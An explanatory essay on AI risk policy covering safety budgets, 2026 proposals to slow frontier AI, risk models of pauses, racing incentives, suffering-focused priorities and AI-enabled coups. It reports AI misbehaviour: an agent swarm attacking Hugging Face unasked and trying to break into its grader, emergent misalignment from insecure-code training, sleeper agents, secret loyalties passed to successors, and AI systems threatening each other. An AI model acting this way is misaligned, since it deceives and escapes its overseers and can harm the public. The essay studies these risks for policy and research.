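The main objection to all these budgets is that nobody knows how much each dollar would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers it by at least 0.1 percentage points. Under Jones's baseline assumptions, the same sum spent on AI safety would lower it by about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much. At that rate, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth about $32 billion and would fail the cost-benefit test badly.

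Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a large set of worlds that fit everything we know about our own. They claim the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. The thought experiment clarifies their claim but isn't evidence for it.

A better reply is that the first few billion dollars would be worthwhile even if they achieved very little. If $10 billion of AI safety work had only a 10 percent chance of doing any good, and would lower the risk by one in 5,000 if it did, the expected reduction would be one in 50,000. That is enough to justify the spending by its benefit to living Americans alone. We also can't infer much about the next $10 billion from Jones's assumption about a whole year's GDP, because funders can start with the most promising work.

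Even so, the first few billion dollars could raise the risk if projects are badly chosen, because, as Gan notes, legitimate safety research can also advance AI capabilities. Choosing well also takes grantmakers, and *We're building grantmaking ai public funding infrastructure*, a 2026 forum post by a project that helps donors find AI safety work, warns that there aren't enough of them to handle the billions of dollars it expects to arrive. These problems are a good reason to increase budgets in stages and check what each stage achieves. They do little to justify keeping budgets near $1.8 billion, because money can also pay for training more grantmakers and testing which research works.

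## The 2026 proposals to pace frontier AI

Safety research needs time as well as money. In 2026, several people who build or study frontier AI (the most capable systems) proposed slowing its development to give safety researchers more time.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems increasingly help build their own successors, which speeds up progress. And in the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the whole internet.

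He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. Now that they have better models to study, he believes "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom gave a similar reason for pausing late.

Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his own forecast, people would die because of a delay. If the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent, a two-year delay would have to lower it by about 1.2 percentage points to leave people alive today no worse off overall, and a one-year delay by about 0.6 points.

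He proposes three steps short of a halt: companies would give outside evaluators the same access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

### Four ways to slow down

*How to pace the US frontier* offers more specific rules. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, published it in August 2026, shortly after frontier AI employees called for such tools in an open letter.

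The simplest rule is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, during which companies would use all their computing power to serve customers. The project presents this as a stopgap until the government can enforce a better rule.

Compute floors would let development continue slowly. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish their safety results and most of the code. If a company secretly used its safety share to build better models, its competitors could then read that research.

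Instead of floors, the government could impose a lag by letting companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old. This would slow progress most when each new model is much better than the last.

The project prefers a cap on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. It admits that this is an enormous risk. US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The cap rewards companies for making systems safer, and slows them down only when that reduces risk. But it relies on the assessors' judgement, which companies could try to influence and a hostile government could abuse.

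The project estimates that if American companies stopped, China would need about a year to catch up. American rules alone could therefore provide about a year of extra time, while an international agreement might provide decades.

### What companies and governments have accepted

Anthropic immediately committed to using outside evaluators. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead delay releasing what they develop.

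The American and Chinese governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

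By November, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a White House accord was encouraging other companies to take similar measures, and the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei also outlines a possible US law, which would include speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

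In early December, the commentator Zvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause comes from fear that China would get ahead, and how much from the benefits lost by going without advanced AI. Companies have started to adopt outside evaluation, but the limits on pace are still proposals.

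### Danger from time and danger from progress

A slowdown gives safety researchers more time, but it also means living longer with AI systems that may already be dangerous. Gan (2026) models both effects in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period between the arrival of AI that can fully automate coding and the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control.

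Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of operating a system with capability F. k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of each advance in capability, when developers train a stronger system whose properties they don't yet know. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards. If H is the sum of λ over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

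Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. If v is the speed of progress, the total is

H = ∫₀¹ h(F)/v(F) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF.

Doubling the speed leaves the second term unchanged but halves the first, because the world spends half as long at each level of capability. Faster progress therefore lowers total risk. Gan credits this way of accounting for risk to *Existential Risk and Growth* (2026), by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and also cites them for an exception, which is that going faster can add risk if the danger of advancing rises more than in proportion to speed. For example, if that danger rises with the square of speed, going faster lowers total risk only while state hazard contributes more of the total than step hazard.

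Safety research gives a reason to slow down. A month's pause lowers total risk if that month's research removes more future danger than operating the current system for the month creates. In Gan's main scenario, this is true at the start of the 18-month period, when the current system is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. An ordinary research pause stops being worthwhile after about 16 months, when the current system is very dangerous and little time is left to benefit from the research.

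### A risk cap with a deadline

Gan takes the main numbers from the AI Futures Project, which offered them as an example. Without any slowdown, the period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The project thought its risk cap could reduce that chance to about 40 percent. Gan treats the cap as a 12-month pause and calculates that, to produce this reduction, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort must remove 8.3 percent of all later danger. Everything else in the analysis depends on this figure, which nobody has measured.

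Gan then asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. Risk would be capped at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, and no stage of development could arrive more than a year late. To meet the cap, safety knowledge must reduce the final system's danger by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. Even if the companies used all their computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17 months in total. They have 30 months, but they must also develop the system in that time. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both limits.

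One policy that can work is to do the safety research first. For a year, companies put all their computing power into safety and serve no customers. Their computing power quadruples during that year, so they can then repeat the original 18-month development path using one-eighth of the new total, instead of the half they would have needed before, and keep using the rest for safety. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed.

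At that level of productivity, the policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

The comparison between 75 and 8 percent mixes two assumptions about safety research. If research is as productive as Gan's fitted figure, the risk is 75 percent at full speed and 2 percent under the policy. If research is 69 percent as productive, the same equations give a risk of about 88 percent at full speed and 8 percent under the policy. On either assumption, the year of delay lowers the risk by more than 70 percentage points.

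### What the delay is worth to people alive today

Gan reports the change in risk and the loss of services separately, but Bostrom's assumptions about lifespan allow a comparison for people alive today. If a catastrophe kills everyone and success gives people another 1,400 years, full speed is worth 0.25 × 1,400, or 350 years per person. If 2.5 percent of people die of other causes during the delay, the policy is worth 0.92 × 0.975 × 1,400, or about 1,256 years per person. At the actual death rate of about 0.75 percent, it is worth slightly more.

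So even someone who gives no weight to future generations should want this delay. That would change only if life after an AI takeover were at least 96 percent as valuable to the people who lived through it as life after a success.

The lost services don't change the result either, because a catastrophe would end those too. The policy provides 87 percent of the five-year services with a 92 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, or 80 percent in expectation. At full speed, only 7 percent of the five-year value arrives in the first two years and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only 25 percent, so the expected total is at most 31 percent.

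This second comparison depends on the risk being high. If the risk at full speed were 10 percent, full speed would still provide at least 90 percent of the services in expectation, more than any policy that gives up 13 percent of them. The case for such a policy would then have to rest on the value of people's lives.

### How weak safety research would have to be

The moral views disagree about a year's delay only when it reduces the risk of catastrophe very little. With a starting risk of 75 percent, the delay breaks even for people alive today if it cuts the risk by about 0.1 percentage points at the actual death rate, or 0.6 points at Bostrom's. On the undiscounted total view, an even smaller reduction is enough. The gap is narrow because launching without the delay would end in catastrophe three times out of four, so it would not save most of the people who die during the delay.

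Gan's equations also show how productive safety research must be for a year's pause to be worthwhile on each view. The table gives these minimums as percentages of the productivity in the main scenario. The calculations assume that the pause comes at the start, safety research continues at its usual level, and computing power doesn't grow. They leave out dangers other than AI.

| Risk at full speed | Undiscounted total view | People alive now, 0.75% die each year | People alive now, 2.5% die each year |
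|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.0% | 8.4% | 28% |

If the overall risk is lower, the threshold stays the same on the total view, because the benefit of the pause and the danger of waiting shrink in the same proportion. For people alive today the threshold rises, because the pause removes less danger but just as many people die during it. Population ethics therefore matters much more to this decision for someone who thinks the risk is 10 percent than for someone who thinks it is 75 percent. The lower figure is in line with the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites.

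### When slowing down makes things worse

If safety research achieved nothing, most slowdowns would only leave people exposed to danger for longer. In Gan's main scenario, compute floors would then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and a lag on research models would raise it by 17. The lag would do more harm because it adds time late in the period, when the systems are most dangerous. Both policies would be bad for people alive today as well as for future generations.

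Even then, an early 12-month pause would lower the risk by almost 5 points. Computing power would keep growing during the pause, so companies would move through the most dangerous levels of capability faster afterwards. That benefit could disappear if, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's exception, rapid advances are disproportionately dangerous.

A monthly risk cap can backfire too. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, a company that slows down to obey the cap needs more than four extra years. The risk in each month stays low, but the company operates dangerous systems for so long that the total risk rises by 20 percentage points. Compute floors would lower the total by 15 points in the same conditions. Even if development takes only the permitted 30 months, the cap alone guarantees only that the total risk stays below about 77 percent.

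The AI Futures Project wants most of the slowdown to come late, when more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's results support this only under certain assumptions. If research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, the best time for a 12-month pause is immediately, and it cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn early on becomes obsolete, the best pause starts after nine months. Even then, it leaves a risk of 27 percent, only slightly below the 30 percent left by an immediate pause.

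### Why competitors might launch anyway

A developer that wants to slow down may still fear that a rival won't. Suppose two countries can each launch a system that has a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Success is worth 100 to the country that launches first and 0 to the other, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each, and if neither launches, both get 0. If a country expects its rival to launch, waiting is worth −500 on average and launching first is worth −450, so it should launch first, even though both countries would be better off if neither launched.

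The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this choice, because the country faces the same risk whether or not it launches first. If extinction counted as a loss of a million instead of 1,000, launching first would still be better by 50. A leader who cares about every future generation would see extinction as a much greater loss than one who cares only about living citizens, but in this race both would launch.

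In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) finds the same effect in a more detailed model, in which competitors choose when to launch as the value of the technology changes. Under some conditions they launch despite an expected loss. Tan calls these conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. On this account, smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything.

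The result depends on both launches being equally dangerous. If the rival's system had only a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, waiting would be worth −400 and the country should wait. The result also depends on the country expecting its rival to launch. If each country were confident that the other would hold back, neither would gain by launching, because launching would be worth −450 and holding back would be worth zero. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which restraint is stable for this reason, provided the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. The size of the catastrophe then matters, as does whether each side can check what the other is doing.

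Tan suggests two ways to make racing less attractive. The first is for the two countries to split the gains from success equally. Launching first and waiting would then both be worth −475, so neither country would have a reason to hurry. The second is to make developers liable for the harm they cause. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability could still deter a reckless launch, because a developer can't know in advance whether a failure would kill everyone or leave survivors who could sue.

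## Suffering-focused priorities: worst-case outcomes before extinction

On a suffering-focused view, some outcomes are worse than human extinction, which most models of AI races and pauses treat as the worst possible outcome. A universe full of people, animals or digital minds could contain far more suffering than Earth ever has, while an empty one would contain none.

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far. It can arise even in a future that is mostly happy. Suppose the Virgo Supercluster held 10^23 people, Bostrom's lower estimate, and 99 percent of them lived wonderful lives while 1 percent lived in constant misery. On the total view this could be a splendid future, even though 10^21 people would be miserable, more than a hundred billion times the present population of the world.

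The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small research organisation that tries to reduce s-risks from advanced AI, mainly by studying how powerful AI systems might come into conflict or develop preferences for causing harm.

### Why the worst futures come first

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* lists Lukas Gloor's 2018 essay *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* among the center's research. Gloor calls a moral view downside-focused if, given the facts, it mainly recommends making bad things less likely. He estimates that a view qualifies if it treats preventing extreme suffering as roughly 100 or 1,000 times more important than creating the best possible happiness.

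He compares two kinds of future, each with a 10 percent chance. In the first, life on Earth continues as it is now, with its poverty, disease and factory farms. In the second, civilisation spreads through space and fills it with suffering. If the second contains a million times as much suffering as the first, then cutting the chance of the second by one percentage point would prevent about 100,000 times as much suffering as turning every future of the first kind into a paradise.

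Gloor thinks a huge pandemic or nuclear war would probably leave survivors who would rebuild, and puts the chance that such a disaster would only delay the settlement of space at 80 to 93 percent. Preventing all such disasters would therefore make settlement somewhat more likely, along with whatever suffering it brings. But it would also avoid a recovery in which politics and values might be worse than they are today. Gloor tentatively concludes that, on a downside-focused view alone, preventing extinction from causes other than AI is unpromising and could even do harm.

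He judges AI differently because AI systems that killed everyone might then settle space themselves, as Barnett also argues. They could cause vast suffering there simply because they didn't care about it, so preventing a takeover can also prevent an s-risk.

### Why its advocates oppose causing extinction

Gloor says plainly that suffering-focused thinkers should not increase extinction risks. An empty universe would contain no suffering, so someone might otherwise conclude that these thinkers should welcome human extinction or even try to bring it about.

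One of his reasons is moral uncertainty. Population ethics is hard, so a person who finds a suffering-focused view plausible should admit that it may be wrong. On many rival views, extinction would be an immense and irreversible loss. Another reason is cooperation. Most people who think about these questions end up strongly opposed to extinction, and groups with different values achieve more by pursuing shared aims than by working against each other. Gloor also thinks morality includes both concern for other people's suffering and duties to respect what they want from their lives. Nearly everyone wants to go on living, and many want humanity to continue after them.

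By his own estimates, an attempt would probably fail on its own terms as well, leaving survivors to rebuild in a more dangerous world.

A strict suffering-focused view still implies that a painless end to all life would be better than a future with more than a little suffering, which is a serious objection to the view. But it doesn't follow that anyone may kill people to bring about the better outcome. The duty not to kill doesn't depend on how good the future would be, just as the objection to a forced AI takeover doesn't depend on how happy humanity's successors would be.

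### Threats and malice

CLR's work has concentrated on deliberately created suffering. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, an earlier plan for CLR's experiments, Taylor named the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between AI systems as the main concern. For example, an AI system that wants resources controlled by a second system, which cares about human welfare, could threaten to create millions of suffering digital minds unless the second system gives way. The threat works only because the second system cares, so giving AI systems good values can also make them vulnerable to threats.

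More capable systems might still fail to reach a deal. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. If each needs time to check what the other has done, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they are incompatible.

People can be malicious too. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, examine leaders with high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. They argue that Hitler, Stalin and Mao showed such traits, and that people like them often seek power and are good at getting it. Such a person in charge of an advanced AI project might ignore warning signs, make threats more readily, or use the technology to hurt people on an unprecedented scale. A sadistic dictator with an obedient AI system and a way to live forever might rule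 permanently, with nobody left to restrain him.

Althaus and Baumann propose developing cheat-proof tests for these traits, which institutions could use to screen candidates for the most powerful jobs. They caution that historians may notice cruelty more in leaders who did great harm, and that ideology or political instability may explain more than personality does. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism "fairly weak". In *Risks from malevolent actors*, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours recommends working on the problem only sometimes, because it knows of fewer good opportunities there than in its top priorities.

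### Near misses and digital minds

Suffering could also be a by-product. An AI system pursuing an unrelated goal might run vast numbers of smaller programs as workers, scientists or overseers, or simulate the evolution of life for research. If some of those programs could suffer, a system indifferent to suffering would cause it for even a slight gain in efficiency. Gloor acknowledges that digital minds may be unable to suffer, but thinks even a 5 percent chance that they can would matter a great deal at this scale.

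Successful alignment would prevent much of this, because a system whose goals included preventing suffering would give up a little efficiency to do so. A near miss, where an AI system's goals are close to what people wanted but wrong in some important way, is more troubling. A system built to create as many happy minds as possible might have a mistaken definition of happiness and create miserable ones instead, whereas a system built to make paperclips has less reason to create minds at all.

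A near miss might also reproduce a mistake in human values. Developers could give a system a definition of suffering that leaves out simple, insect-like digital minds, and later generations might be unable to correct it. Gloor thinks most near misses would involve no more suffering than an ordinary alignment failure, but the worst could involve much more.

He therefore thinks that, on a downside-focused view, alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly good if researchers ignore this danger, and very good if they take it seriously. He favours systems that people can still correct after launch, and warns against trying to specify human values completely in early designs.

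### Making conflict less terrible

If conflict between AI systems can't always be prevented, it might still be possible to make it less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off regardless of how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so there is no need to predict who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives an example in which two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or give way. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the first country's listed first.

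| Choices | With armies | Without armies: score the representatives use | Without armies: what the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |
| First demands, second gives way | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| First gives way, second demands | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Both give way | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The improvement works as follows:

1. By default both countries raise armies, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one. If both representatives then demand the desert, there is a war.
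2. Both countries instead tell their representatives to raise no army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one.
3. The representatives now face the same scores as before, so they should make the same choices. Anyone who would have demanded the desert with an army demands it without one.
4. If both demand it, each country gets 1 instead of −10. Every other result stays the same.

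The false score in the second step is essential. If representatives used the true value of 1 for a clash, demanding would always beat giving way, so both would demand. A country that would have won the desert, worth 3, would then get only 1 and have a reason to refuse the arrangement.

If the chance of a clash is 10 percent, each country gains 1.1 on average, and neither loses anything if there would have been no clash. They also don't have to agree on a fair way to divide the desert, which is often what such disputes are about.

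A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it the following year, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann explains that an agent adds a goal it previously didn't care about, hoping that threats will target that goal instead. For example, an AI system that cares about people might come to care just as much about keeping a worthless file. A rival that would have threatened to torture simulated people can then threaten to delete the file. The system gives in as often as before, so the rival has no reason to object. If negotiations fail and the rival carries out its threat, it deletes the file and nobody suffers.

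In practice, the rival has to believe that the system really cares about the file. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides may not know how attractive a threat against the new goal is compared with a threat against the old one. DiGiovanni warns that an agent that expects conflict to be harmless may demand more, as an insured driver may take more risks. Others would then refuse to take part. Two agents might also end up in conflict over which safe Pareto improvement to use.

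DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to adopt such methods by default, but worries that people or early AI systems could rule them out by accident. For example, a company might forbid its system to change its goals without human approval as a precaution. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. An exception for such cases would allow it to.

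### What the centre worked on in 2025 and 2026

The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) *2025 Plans* prioritised relationships with AI companies and government safety institutes, and building a reputation in one area of language model research. During the year, CLR settled on two main programmes, on safe Pareto improvements and on the personas that language models adopt.

The second programme grew out of an experiment to which CLR researchers contributed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page, the team trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. Some of the models then behaved maliciously in conversations unrelated to code, such as by claiming that AI should enslave humans. In some cases, up to half of the answers were misaligned.

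CLR helped develop a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During training, researchers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, and they remove it afterwards. The model then shows much less of the behaviour when nobody asks for it. Later work by CLR researchers found that prompts resembling the training instruction can still bring the behaviour out.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* explains why such traits matter for s-risks. CLR would rather misaligned AI systems were indifferent to people than malicious, because an indifferent system might kill everyone, but a spiteful or sadistic one might keep people alive to hurt them. CLR used to focus on measuring traits that make conflict dangerous, but with this agenda it mainly studies how spite, sadism and a desire to punish arise, including outside conflict.

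For 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) planned to turn its work on safe Pareto improvements into specific requests to AI companies. It is also designing tests of whether current models recommend commitments that would rule these methods out. CLR's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, a notice for an online course held that August, estimated that the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff worked on the subject. CLR had asked donors for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, about 0.02% of that year's expected private funding for AI safety.

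Neither programme focuses mainly on malevolent leaders or the treatment of digital minds. CLR's older list of priorities included malevolent leaders, but CLR now describes that list as outdated, though still partly relevant.

### What a pause would change

To judge the one-year pause on a suffering-focused view, let s be the expected suffering after an ordinary successful launch, f the expected suffering after a failed one, and W the suffering in a worst-case future, such as a war in which AI systems torture digital minds. If the pause moves a probability Δ from failure to success, and a probability ω from the worst case to success, it reduces expected suffering by

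Δ(f − s) + ω(W − s).

Suppose s is 1, f is 5 and W is 1,000. Lowering the risk of failure by one percentage point then prevents 0.04 units of suffering. A pause that raised the chance of the worst case by one in 25,000 would cancel that benefit. If a failed launch would leave an empty universe, f is 0, and the extra safety counts slightly against the pause, but lowering the chance of the worst case by one in 100,000 would offset this.

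These values are invented, but the result holds whenever the worst case is far worse than the other outcomes. The fall from 10 to 9 percent decides the question on the total view but hardly matters here. The lost year also matters little, although a year's delay in curing painful diseases would matter more to someone who doubted that anyone could influence the distant future.

Whether a pause is good therefore depends on what happens during it. An agreement between the United States and China could make a race less likely and give both sides time to build systems that can bargain without threats. A pause by American companies alone might do the opposite if it gave China time to catch up, because it could leave two equally powerful rivals, each able to threaten the other.

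A pause could also help or hinder malevolent people. Governments could use the time to stop any single person from controlling an advanced system. But reckless leaders are the most likely to cheat on an agreement, and malevolent people could later gain the powers created to enforce a pause.

The effect on near misses depends on how researchers spend the year. Making systems easier to correct would reduce the danger. Trying to give them a complete set of human values might turn some indifferent failures into near misses. On a suffering-focused view, that would be worse overall even if the chance of takeover fell.

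A suffering-focused thinker thus has good reason to support a pause if rivals agree to it and researchers use it to make AI systems correctable, but little reason to support one that only lets a competitor catch up. Gloor doesn't analyse a one-year pause, but he lists buying time to think among the measures likely to help on both downside-focused and more optimistic views. He also strongly favours work to prevent AI arms races.

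### How likely the worst cases are

All of this depends on probabilities that nobody knows. CLR itself says that no specific path to catastrophe stands out as particularly likely, and Gloor thinks futures as bad as his worst example are very rare. If a change in probability of one in 25,000 can decide whether a pause is good, no forecast is precise enough to settle the question.

Gloor replies that there are many routes to vast suffering, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If five independent routes each have a 1 percent chance, the chance of at least one occurring is nearly 5 percent. But there are also many routes to good futures, and people will be trying to reach those, while extreme suffering usually requires things to go wrong in a particular way. Threats and sadism are the main exceptions, because someone causes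 the suffering on purpose. CLR's focus on them is therefore easier to defend than general pessimism about the future.

Fanaticism is also a problem here, as it is for Bostrom's astronomical numbers. Some researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk address a related problem in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, which the center lists among its 2025 work. The paper develops ways to set aside consequences when we have no idea what would be best, and argues that doing so favours helping people in the near term over trying to improve the far future.

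Another objection is that humanity should focus on surviving and let wiser descendants decide how much suffering matters. Gloor thinks thoughtful, compassionate people will probably avoid the worst futures if they end up in control. The danger is that they never get control, and keeping humanity alive doesn't by itself prevent that.

### How much happiness should count

Many people reject the priority on suffering itself. They would say that the happy lives also matter in the future where 99 percent of people flourish and 1 percent are miserable. If a miserable life is as bad as a happy one is good, that future is overwhelmingly good. It is bad overall only if each miserable life counts for more than 99 happy ones, a threshold just below the lower of Gloor's two weights.

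Suffering-focused thinkers point out that the worst pain people know seems far stronger than the greatest pleasure, and that creating a happy person never seems as urgent as helping someone in agony. Gloor considers an evolutionary reply to the first point. Natural selection may have made intense, lasting happiness hard to reach because an animal that could feel perfectly content at will would stop looking for food. Advanced technology might remove that limit, in which case the comparison between pain and pleasure in today's brains would be poor evidence about future minds. The claim about urgency would be unaffected because it concerns what people owe to those who suffer, not how happy anyone could become.

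The weight given to suffering matters less for some measures than for others. Preventing space settlement would rule out happy lives as well as miserable ones, so it appeals only to people who give suffering a very high weight. A surrogate goal that diverts a threat from people to a worthless file prevents suffering without preventing any happy lives, so it is worth having at any of these weights if it works.

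## Ranking misaligned takeover, concentrated human power and extinction

Anyone who wants to reduce the risks from AI has to decide which disaster to work on first. The candidates include human extinction, vast suffering, a takeover by AI systems that leaves most people alive, and lasting control by a small group of people using obedient AI systems. People who agree on how likely these outcomes are may still rank them differently.

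### Four outcomes under four moral views

The table below ranks four outcomes from 1 (least bad) to 4 (worst). The person-affecting column counts people alive now. The human-partial column is for someone who gives special weight to humanity's survival and little or none to the welfare of AI systems.

Applying the total view requires numbers, and the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose a future in which people share control broadly is worth 100. An AI civilisation that follows a takeover is worth 20, which is in the middle of the range that one participant in an exchange with Barnett suggested. Rule by a small group is worth 10 if it is permanent, but there is a 20 percent chance that the group eventually loses power to the rest of humanity, which would make the future worth 100. The expected value of rule by a small group is then 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10, or 28.

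The other columns assume that AI systems would usually be indifferent to people, and that human rulers would usually kill fewer people but sometimes be cruel.

| Outcome | Total view | Person-affecting view | Suffering-focused view | Human-partial view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction with no successors | 4: no welfare afterwards | 3=: everyone alive now dies | 1: no more human or digital suffering | 3=: humanity ends |
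| AI takeover that kills everyone | 3: the AI civilisation has some welfare | 3=: everyone alive now dies, and successors don't count | 2: some suffering as a by-product, but little cruelty | 3=: humanity ends, and AI can't replace it |
| AI takeover that most people survive | 2: the same AI civilisation, plus a few billion people | 2: most people live, but at the mercy of AI systems | 3: the survivors may suffer too | 2: humanity continues without control |
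| Lasting rule by a small human group | 1: control may return to everyone else | 1: probably the fewest deaths | 4: rulers may be sadistic or vengeful | 1: humans stay in control |

On the total view, the two AI takeovers are nearly tied, because a few billion survivors add little to a civilisation spread across galaxies. The person-affecting and human-partial columns have the same ranks for different reasons. If a takeover killed 90 percent of people and left a thriving community, a person-affecting thinker would count the loss of more than seven billion lives, while someone who cared mainly about humanity's survival might be relieved. Ranking an outcome highly in the suffering-focused column is not a recommendation to cause it, and Gloor's reasons for not increasing extinction risk still apply.

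### How a small group could take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how one person or a small group could seize a country by using AI systems that outperform the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies are vulnerable too.

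One route to concentrated human power is to replace people with AI systems loyal to a single leader. Even dictators currently need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A head of state could push for military robots that put the leader's orders first, despite legal limits on the leader's power. Strikes and civil disobedience would then lose much of their force, because AI systems could do the strikers' jobs. The leader could eventually replace loyal supporters too, and would then need nobody's help.

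The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company could order its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which could then build it into their successors. Experiments have already produced "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Armies would test systems before using them, but might miss a hidden loyalty if the company's technology was far ahead of theirs.

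A small group could also keep the most capable systems for itself. Few organisations can afford to develop them, and once AI systems can improve themselves, the leading project might get far ahead. A group with sole access to millions of superintelligent systems could use them to design weapons without human engineers who might report it, or to hack into robots the army already uses. It wouldn't need to control the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

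Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar combine these routes in a fictional example. In 2030 the US government puts all frontier AI development into one project and gives its director broad authority. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Later, fearing the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has the AI systems make every new system secretly loyal to him. Military drones, tanks and communications come to depend on the new systems. When the president escalates a conflict abroad, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

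A small group might not need a coup to take power, and safeguards designed only to stop military coups would not prevent this. In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), Hadshar observes that no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent, but she warns that AI could concentrate power far more. In one scenario from her interview with 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters choose whoever offers them the most money, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe.

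### Safeguards and who could remove them

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that auditors check AI systems for secret loyalties, and that developers disclose what their systems can do and monitor how people use them. Strong security should also stop insiders from tampering with training. A commenter added that outside hackers could tamper with it too, by impersonating a trusted employee or secretly changing the training code.

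Developers sometimes train "helpful-only" models, which follow harmful instructions that ordinary models refuse. Another commenter asked why helpful-only models should exist, since a model that refuses to help with a coup is a defence against one. Someone replied that companies could use ordinary models for internal work, make helpful-only versions just for safety tests, and delete them afterwards.

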